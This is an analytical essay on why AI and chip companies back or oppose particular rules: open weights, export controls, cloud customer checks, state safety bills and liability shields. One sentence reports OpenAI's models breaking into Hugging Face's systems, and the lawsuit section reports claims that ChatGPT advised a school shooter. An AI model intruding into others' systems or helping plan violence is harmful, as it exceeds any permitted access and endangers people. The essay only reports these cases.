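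New signatures contradicted that explanation within a weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported on July 27 that Google and OpenAI had signed but Anthropic had not. By August 3, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX, but still not Anthropic.

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a model's flaws will be found sooner if many people examine it. An incident that same month gave this some support. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused for security reasons, so it had to use open ones.

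Amodei replied on July 27. He called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He said chips and distillation were helping China build powerful open models, but he did not ask for a ban on open weights.

Commercial interest explains many of the signatures. Meta and Mistral publish models, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. Commercial interest also gives Anthropic a reason not to sign, because free substitutes could force down the price of its models. OpenAI faces the same threat but signed. Around the same time, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and that OpenAI had objected to distillation, which the letter defends as a widely used technique. The letter opposes no particular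 bill and doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI's signature is weaker evidence of its views than Anthropic's refusal is of Anthropic's.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Critics have made a similar charge against OpenAI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in the AI industry because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require.

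Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He says many of the rules it has supported exempt developers below a certain revenue or training cost, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn defends regulation more generally by comparing AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is reassuring about regulation in general but not about frontier AI, which has so few competitors that losing even one would matter.

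Amodei's defence is convincing for the state safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. It is weaker for controls on chips and distillation, which would directly burden the developers of cheap competing models. A revenue threshold in a safety law doesn't protect those developers from such controls. There is a national-security case for the controls that is unrelated to Anthropic's sales, but they would also benefit the company, so its support for them is poor evidence of its motives.

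Researchers who study capture in AI policy worry mostly about the opposite outcome. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US policy. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. These counts reflect experts' concerns in 2024 and don't measure how well any of the methods worked.

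Birhane and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to TUN's *Study: Big AI Uses Big Tobacco Tactics to Shape Regulation*. Among the most common was shaping the public story, usually by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. News articles cover only the lobbying that journalists notice. Zeerak Talat, the senior author, also cautioned that the study could not establish that attempts at capture had disenfranchised citizens.

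On this evidence, the companies arguing against rules deserve at least as much suspicion as those arguing for them.

### Google, OpenAI and the Massachusetts evaluators

Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts Senate's proposal to require independent evaluations every four months, while Anthropic backed it. The evaluations would cost far more than a yearly compliance audit, but few companies could afford them more easily than Google and OpenAI. If market leaders wanted costly rules to keep others out, both companies should have welcomed the proposal.

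The revenue threshold explains part of this, because the evaluations would burden the leaders without keeping any start-ups out of the market. The kind of cost also matters, and OpenAI complained mainly about delay. A large company can easily afford an audit fee, but a month's delay costs it more than it costs a small company because it has more sales to postpone. OpenAI was willing to accept a lighter rule, and Axios reports that it endorsed a version of the Massachusetts bill that left out the independent testing.

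Anthropic would face the same delays with no other large business to cushion them, so market position does not easily explain its support unless it could comply much more cheaply than its rivals. Kennard's condition gives a rough estimate of the cost advantage it would need. With only the three leaders competing, Anthropic would profit if its cost per unit rose by less than two-thirds of the average increase at Google and OpenAI. If two exempt developers of open-weight models were competing for the same customers, the limit would fall to 40% of that average. Outsiders do not know what evaluations cost each company, and the formula ignores fixed costs and delays, but an advantage that large would be surprising, because all three companies already test their own models extensively.

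## Does owning chips and data centres change a company's position?

Google owns the data centres that run its models and OpenAI rents most of its computing power, yet both opposed the Massachusetts evaluators. Owning or renting compute might still affect which rules a company opposes, because compute is one of the industry's largest costs. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

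A company that owns chips has already paid for them and loses money if a rule keeps them idle. A chip seller loses sales if a rule stops some customers from buying. A cloud provider, which rents computing power to other businesses, may have to investigate its customers and turn some away. A lab that rents computing power from others has few chips of its own to sit idle, and it may gain if a rule makes chips scarcer for its competitors.

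### Sellers, owners and renters

| Group | Companies | What blurs the category |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Nvidia, AMD | Nvidia also invests in companies that use its chips |
| Cloud owners | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | All three design chips of their own and train their own models |
| Owners that mainly use their own compute | Meta, xAI | Meta also rents from cloud companies |
| Renters | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both have made very large long-term commitments |

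*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects that year, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI.

Any sorting of companies by whether they own chips and data centres is approximate. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations. They note that companies often have several roles at once and that public documents leave out private deals.

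Long-term contracts put companies that rent chips in a position more like that of companies that own them. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and the next month Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion. Suppose one company owns $100 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and another has promised to pay $20 billion a year for rented ones. If a regulator blocked a new model for three months and the chips stood idle, each company would waste $5 billion.

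In practice, a cloud owner and a lab that rents chips would both use them for older models or for research, so they would lose less than if the chips sat idle. A cloud owner could also rent its spare capacity to someone else, which a lab's contract may make harder. A renter with a large commitment may therefore lose more from a delay than a cloud owner.

### Export controls: Nvidia against Anthropic

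The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended the controls to most of the world to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Fewer than 20 countries could have imported the chips without a cap.

Nvidia condemned the diffusion rule when it appeared, while Anthropic wanted it to be stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to lower the caps on most countries' chip imports, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). It also asked for a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits.

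Nvidia had a financial reason to disagree. When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the limits on China. He argued that American companies selling abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A Chinese lab that can't buy American chips has more reason to buy from Huawei, whose products then improve. Supporters of controls reply that Chinese labs need the computing power now, and that Huawei can't yet replace American chips.

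Anthropic's position also fits its commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers of cheap open-weight models. The government tightened the rules again in November 2026. *The Business Times* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

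OpenAI also rents its compute and faces the same Chinese competitors, but it asked for more countries to be allowed to import chips without a cap. Meyer reports that it also suggested a global ban on Huawei chips and some Chinese models, so it was willing to limit Chinese competitors by other means. The difference may come from its plans abroad. Two months later, OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, a country whose chip imports the diffusion rule had capped.

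The cloud owners disagreed as well. Google disliked the whole rule because of its "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft wanted more countries to be able to import chips without a cap, but it also wanted stronger enforcement of a clause that restricted the most advanced chips to data centres the government had certified as secure. Microsoft competes with small providers in Asia and the Middle East, and it said stronger enforcement would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through those that do little to vet their customers.

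The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

### The GAIN AI Act: who gets chips first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have required chip companies to meet American demand before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia opposed the act as unnecessary interference in the market, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

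Several of Nvidia's customers took the other side. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, a Reuters story carried by Ammon News. The Decoder, drawing on the same report, lists Anthropic as a third supporter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report and Amazon declined to comment, so the claim about Amazon rests on the *Journal*'s sources.

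Besides giving US buyers priority, the bill would have let "trusted entities" ship chips abroad without a government licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). That would have saved time and paperwork for a cloud company with data centres in dozens of countries, while Nvidia would have carried most of the bill's burden.

Neither chip priority nor the licence exemption fully explains who supported the measure. Meta buys enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have gained from priority, but it took no position. Google also took no position, though its worldwide cloud business could have used the exemption. Google relies heavily on chips it designs itself, which may have made priority for Nvidia chips less valuable to it. But Amazon also makes its own AI chips, and it supported the measure.

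| Company | Group | AI diffusion rule, early 2025 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip seller | Opposed | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Cloud owner | Wanted more countries uncapped and stronger security enforcement | Supported |
| Google | Cloud owner | Opposed | No position |
| Amazon | Cloud owner | – | Supported privately, according to the *Journal* |
| Meta | Owner and user | No published proposal | No position |
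| OpenAI | Renter | Wanted more countries uncapped | – |
| Anthropic | Renter | Wanted tighter caps | Supported, according to the *Journal* |

(A dash means that the accounts cited here give no position.)

White House officials told the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that it would have little effect because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep the bill out of the annual defence package.

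Some of the bill's ideas soon returned in a regulation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip than the H20. Its default had previously been to refuse them. The seller had to certify that US customers had enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The total computing power it exported under the policy could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the US, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia had fought a priority rule that would have restricted its exports, but this one came with access to a market that had been almost closed to its better chips.

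### Making cloud companies check their customers

A company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later.

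Microsoft endorsed identity checks on cloud customers in its 2023 statement on AI governance, before the government proposed them in 2024. The statement borrowed the "know your customer" principle from banking, where a bank must establish who its clients are. A provider of Microsoft's size can spread the cost of such checks over many more customers than a smaller American provider can. But the government's proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers. Customers who disliked the checks could have moved to foreign cloud companies, which would have been, in Kennard's terms, competitors that the rule didn't reach.

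Customer checks became binding through export licences instead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, the January 2026 policy required Chinese buyers of H200 chips to screen out prohibited remote users. Exporters also had to list any intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

The November 2026 rule went much further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data-centre operators must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those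 that online shops and social media companies use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

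The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but it exempts chips going to companies with a US headquarters or parent if the shipper meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider expanding in Malaysia can therefore keep importing chips while a local competitor waits for a licence. The rule is likely to hurt Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot.

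American providers may still lose Chinese customers, because the limit on remote access applies to them too. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and their comments should show whether American providers value the exemption more than the business they might lose. If they do, a cloud company's position will have depended more on its parent's nationality than on its ownership of data centres.

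### Nvidia under pressure

Nvidia's public position softened in late 2026, though it still sold chips. In September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or weaken the China provisions in the new defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By early November, before the remote-access rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

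On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for adding the chip controls to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that congressional leaders had already agreed, and describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips.
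- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, which would affect the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

Long before this, the House voted 369–22 for a separate Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

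Huang testified to Scott's committee the same day. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, which is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act. He took no position there on the three bills, but promised that Nvidia would comply with whatever the government decided. Under questioning he seems to have supported Banks's bill, because Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

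By then, Nvidia had less revenue at stake in China. It had stopped selling the H200 there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. That is about 4% of the $57 billion in total revenue Nvidia had reported for one quarter a year earlier.

The political pressure had also grown. Investigators were asking about smuggled chips. Huang had resigned and then returned as chief executive after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. According to NPR, the administration had resisted further controls on foreign access before the scandal. The Commerce Department seems to have resisted to the end, since its own announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security,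 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This looks like hedging in Meckling's sense, because if Congress is going to require tracking anyway, Nvidia would presumably prefer a system it designed.

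### Safety rules for models

Chip rules restrict who may buy or rent hardware. Safety rules set out what a developer must do before and after it releases a model, and they mostly apply regardless of who owns the hardware. California's compute threshold, for example, is based on the number of calculations used in training, whether the developer owned or rented the chips.

Companies that own data centres took different positions on the five state measures from those that rent them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent, each supported at least two of the measures, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which own data centres, publicly endorsed none. The four owners also have large businesses outside AI, which could equally explain why they kept quiet or left the matter to trade associations.

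xAI is the best case for separating the two explanations, because in 2024 it was a specialised lab that was building a huge data centre of its own in Memphis. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 that August, which counts against the idea that owners resist safety rules. One post by a chief executive is thin evidence, however, and xAI made no known statement on the later bills.

OpenAI's change in position also counts against an effect of ownership. Between 2024 and 2026 it took on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, which should have made it more wary of anything that could delay a model. But it moved from opposing SB 1047 to supporting the Illinois audits, though the audits were part of a much milder law.

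Owning chips and data centres helps to explain which chip rules a company cares about, but it does not predict whether the company will support a safety rule for models. Owners and renters are each split even over whether the government should be able to block a model's release. Ownership should matter most on this question, because an order to hold back a model is the kind of safety rule most likely to leave chips idle. Among the owners, Microsoft already had a vast network of data centres when it accepted licensing in 2023, while Meta rejects any review before release. The two renters, Anthropic and OpenAI, also disagree about blocking releases.

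## How does exposure to lawsuits shape a company's position?

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have excused AI developers from paying for most catastrophes. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, although both companies lead the market, rent most of their computing power and sell little besides AI. Market position and computing power therefore don't explain the disagreement, but liability exposure might. Liability exposure is how much a firm could lose in lawsuits over harm its products cause or contribute to.

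### Why a firm with little money fears lawsuits less

A government can require precautions in advance, or it can let injured people sue afterwards and leave each company to decide how much care is worth paying for. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that determine which works better: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well for ordinary accidents. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company owns or would be hard to trace, as with much pollution.

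Lawsuits and regulation can partly replace each other. Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is often best. The minimum safety standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

In his model, a firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident. The accident does harm h, victims sue with probability q, and the firm has assets y. The firm chooses x to minimise

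x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

The last term means that a firm pays for the whole harm or loses everything it has, whichever is smaller.

Suppose an AI product has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and victims are certain to sue and win. A firm with more than $10 billion in assets faces an expected cost of $10 million a year. A firm with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $100,000, even though its product is just as dangerous.

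Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of an accident. The rich firm buys it because it saves $5 million in expected damages, but the small firm doesn't because it would save only $50,000. The table adds two legal changes a company might lobby for.

| Expected yearly cost | Rich firm | Firm with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | $10 million | $100,000 |
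| Safety measure | $7 million | $2.05 million |
| Safety measure that also counts as a full defence in court | $2 million | $2 million |
| No safety measure, damages capped at $1 billion | $1 million | $100,000 |

The defence saves the rich firm $5 million a year and the cap saves it $6 million, compared with its best choice under ordinary law. The small firm gains nothing from either. Rich firms should therefore seek caps, rules that give a company a defence if it follows them, and safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions, and they should resist rules that create new grounds for suits. Small firms should worry more about the cost of required precautions. A rich firm might even welcome a law requiring the safety measure, since it would buy the measure anyway, while its small competitor would buy it only if required.

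Under the cap, the rich firm can lose only $1 billion. Halving the risk is then worth just $500,000 a year to it, so it stops buying the safety measure. A government that grants a cap has to find another way to keep companies careful.

The example treats bankruptcy as only a $100 million loss, but a founder may fear it far more than that. It also overstates how accountable rich firms would be in the worst cases. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls a firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, and a catastrophe costing $10 trillion would make every AI developer judgment-proof.

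A company can have a legitimate reason for wanting a compliance defence. Under most accident law, liability depends on whether the company was careless, and courts sometimes judge that wrongly, so companies may spend too much on precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to its inventor, meeting a safety standard should sometimes block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their argument depends on the standard being demanding, but companies that ask for the defence usually also want a say in setting the standard.

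### Nuclear power: a cap as the price of entry

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and the makers of reactor parts expressed "a categorical unwillingness" to take part unless Congress limited their liability, as Chief Justice Warren Burger later recounted in a Supreme Court opinion. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse, which built reactors, testified that the company could not risk its financial stability for a relatively small project. Rich firms face this problem because a lawsuit over a small part of their business can reach everything else they own.

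A 1957 government study estimated that the worst nuclear accident might cause $7 billion in property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of that year limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, with the government paying up to $500 million of it.

In the 1970s, a federal trial court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power would not complete two nuclear plants without the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents. Nuclear companies had an incentive to exaggerate their reluctance to build without the limits, but the court reached its finding after four days of hearings. The industry still considers the limits a prerequisite for building any new reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In 2024, Congress extended the system through 2065.

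People living near the Duke plants challenged the act, and the trial court agreed that it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1978. Burger pointed out that the cap did not weaken federal licensing, and that an accident might bankrupt the utility anyway. Shavell's theory would suggest this arrangement, in which licensing makes companies careful when lawsuits no longer do. Reactor owners must also waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

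The present cap is much higher, and reactor owners share liability for one another's accidents. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors can owe up to $158 million per reactor. With the site's insurance, the total comes to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge. The largest claims so far, about $71 million, followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion in damage to the public.

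Nuclear companies did not split over the liability cap. It protected both suppliers and utilities, and the market barely existed, so no company could expect to gain from a competitor's exposure to lawsuits.

### Sex trafficking and the platforms

Internet companies split in 2017, when some were far more exposed to lawsuits than others. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts had used it to dismiss trafficking victims' claims against Backpage, a classified ad site. In August 2017 a group of senators proposed an exception that would let victims sue and states prosecute websites that knowingly helped sex traffickers.

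The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed the bill. Oracle endorsed it in September, and IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also supported it. All of these companies were rich, so wealth alone can't explain the split. Google and Facebook sold advertising alongside material that billions of people had posted, while Oracle and IBM mainly sold software and services to other businesses. In Shavell's formula, exposure depends on both a company's assets and its chance of causing harm. Oracle and IBM had large assets but almost no chance of causing this kind of harm.

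Oracle's low exposure to lawsuits meant it could support the bill with little risk, and its rivalry with Google may have given it a reason to do so. Oracle had been suing Google since 2010 for billions of dollars over the use of its Java software in Android phones, and the bill threatened to make Google's business riskier.

The Internet Association dropped its opposition and backed the bill in November 2017, after the sponsors narrowed the definition of knowing help. Facebook, Google and Twitter had testified to Congress that same week about Russian interference in the 2016 election, which made it politically difficult to defend immunity for websites that sex traffickers used. The association's change of position was probably a hedge in Meckling's sense. The Senate passed the final bill 97–2 in March 2018. Within days, Craigslist closed its personal ads, saying it could not take the risk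 without jeopardising its other services.

### The liability clauses of SB 1047

Liability for catastrophic harm was the most controversial part of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it would have let the state attorney general seek damages as well as civil penalties. Victims could probably also have cited a developer's breach of its duties under the bill in ordinary negligence cases.

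The bill would have let a court ignore a group's corporate structure and make affiliated companies pay if the group had arranged that structure to avoid liability and it would get in the way of collecting a judgment from the developer. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under it to customers.

In August 2024 legislators replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. Under the final text, a court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how closely the developer had followed it. A good protocol would have helped the developer's defense but not guaranteed that it would succeed.

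Anthropic had asked for something close to this. In its July letter, it urged legislators to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurred and more on holding developers responsible for catastrophes that happened. A company that feared lawsuits above all would probably not have asked for that. But Anthropic had less to lose, since investors then valued it at about $18 billion, while Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were each worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic cautiously approved of the amendments, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still objected.

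Another amendment protected start-ups but did little for Meta. Someone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model would not have counted as its developer, so the duties would have stayed with the company that originally trained it. Meta would have remained responsible for altered copies that it could not monitor or recall. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article on the bill, records critics' fear that liability would discourage developers from sharing their models.

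OpenAI's opposition is weaker evidence for the theory, because its main argument was for federal regulation.

### Who is being sued

Families have brought most of the prominent injury cases against companies with popular consumer chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI. In January 2026, Google and chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' claims over harm to young users. That spring, relatives of a school shooting victim sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to use a firearm and when to strike to cause the most casualties. By June, a lawsuit over a teenager's fatal overdose named OpenAI and Altman, and Florida had sued the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

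Plaintiffs must show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is often hard when a person acted on its answers. Faegre Drinker reports that OpenAI, responding to a state investigation of a 2025 shooting and a later homicide, said ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged crime. If courts accept such arguments, the chance that a developer must pay for harm (q in Shavell's formula) is low, and even a rich developer has less to fear from lawsuits.

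Anthropic's largest known legal cost is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI also faces copyright suits, and its much larger consumer business leaves it more exposed to personal injury claims.

Some proposed rules would increase companies' exposure to lawsuits. Illinois's HB 5044 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, testified for the bill in May 2026 (EPIC, 2026). OpenAI has supported some other rules on young users, including California's SB 1119 on companion chatbots, which it endorsed in an August letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026). A company facing lawsuits involving teenagers may want a statute to spell out which safeguards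 are adequate, though it may also want to be seen supporting child safety.

### SB 3444: the Illinois liability shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill that divided OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026, would have given developers the protection from liability that, according to the theory, a rich firm wants. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The model had to do so either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be criminal if a person did it.

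To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing a model, and publish a transparency report with the model. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements, so the large developers that had signed the code of practice would have had to do little new.

In the worked example, the shield would remove most of the rich firm's $10 million expected cost, leaving only the cases where a court found recklessness. The shield would also have applied only above a threshold of harm, with the odd result that a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for a chemical attack that injured 90 people and nothing for one that injured 110.

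*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) cites two law professors who criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law typically makes companies pay for harm from highly dangerous activities, whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the bill would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. The bill covered only catastrophes, so Anthropic overstated its reach by calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" against all liability. The shooting, suicide and overdose cases against OpenAI could have gone ahead unchanged.

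OpenAI distanced itself from the liability shield within weeks. In written testimony that May, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the shield and had backed the bill because it contributed to consistent national standards, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She wrote that some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence about the shield for endorsement.

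The bill's text makes her explanation hard to accept. SB 3444 required developers to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report only if they wanted the shield. Without the shield, almost nothing in the bill would have had any effect. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI". More likely, OpenAI wanted the protection, or at least was happy to have it, until the public reaction made it too damaging to defend. The bill never left committee, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

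Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 clearly contradicts the prediction. By May 2026 the company was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, about fifty times its value when it commented on SB 1047, and more than OpenAI's. It had a great deal to protect, yet it opposed a liability shield that would have covered it on the same terms as its competitor. Perhaps it believed developers should pay for catastrophes. It may also have expected to cause fewer of them than its rivals, or have valued its reputation for safety more than the protection.

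Anthropic also supported SB 3261, which Munis reports would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The clause would have burdened OpenAI much more, because ChatGPT is popular with teenagers, while Anthropic requires users of its own chatbot to be adults. So although a rich firm backing a new ground for suits looks like another failure of the prediction, Anthropic's position resembled Oracle's in 2017. Anthropic and OpenAI both later supported SB 315, a successor to SB 3261, but this doesn't show that either would accept new lawsuits, because that law creates no private right to sue.

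The richest developers should have wanted the liability shield most, but neither Munis nor Transformer names Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta as a supporter or opponent of the bill. They may have expected it to fail without their help, and may also have preferred to let OpenAI take the criticism.

### When insurers exclude AI

Insurance normally lets a company pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the small risk of a ruinous lawsuit. Shavell explains that if the insurer can observe how careful a company is, it can charge a careful company less, so the company still has a reason to reduce the risk. Otherwise, the insurer will typically sell only partial cover, because a fully insured company would have little reason to take care.

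Insurers have begun to withdraw from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that remove generative AI harms from general liability cover. These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble buying enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 3% of the harm in the worked example.

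A developer without adequate insurance has to pay claims with its own money, which should make a rich one keener on a cap on liability or a compliance defence. An underinsured developer also has a reason to accept outside audits, because insurers could then see how careful it is and might offer more cover. That could be part of why OpenAI came to support audits, although the company hasn't said so.

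American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides replacement coverage. AI companies have no equivalent, and they are in a weaker position to demand one than Westinghouse and the utilities were. The nuclear companies could refuse to build reactors until Congress limited their liability, but OpenAI and its competitors have already released their products and can't credibly threaten to stay out of the market.

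## When do companies want one national law, and how strong a one?

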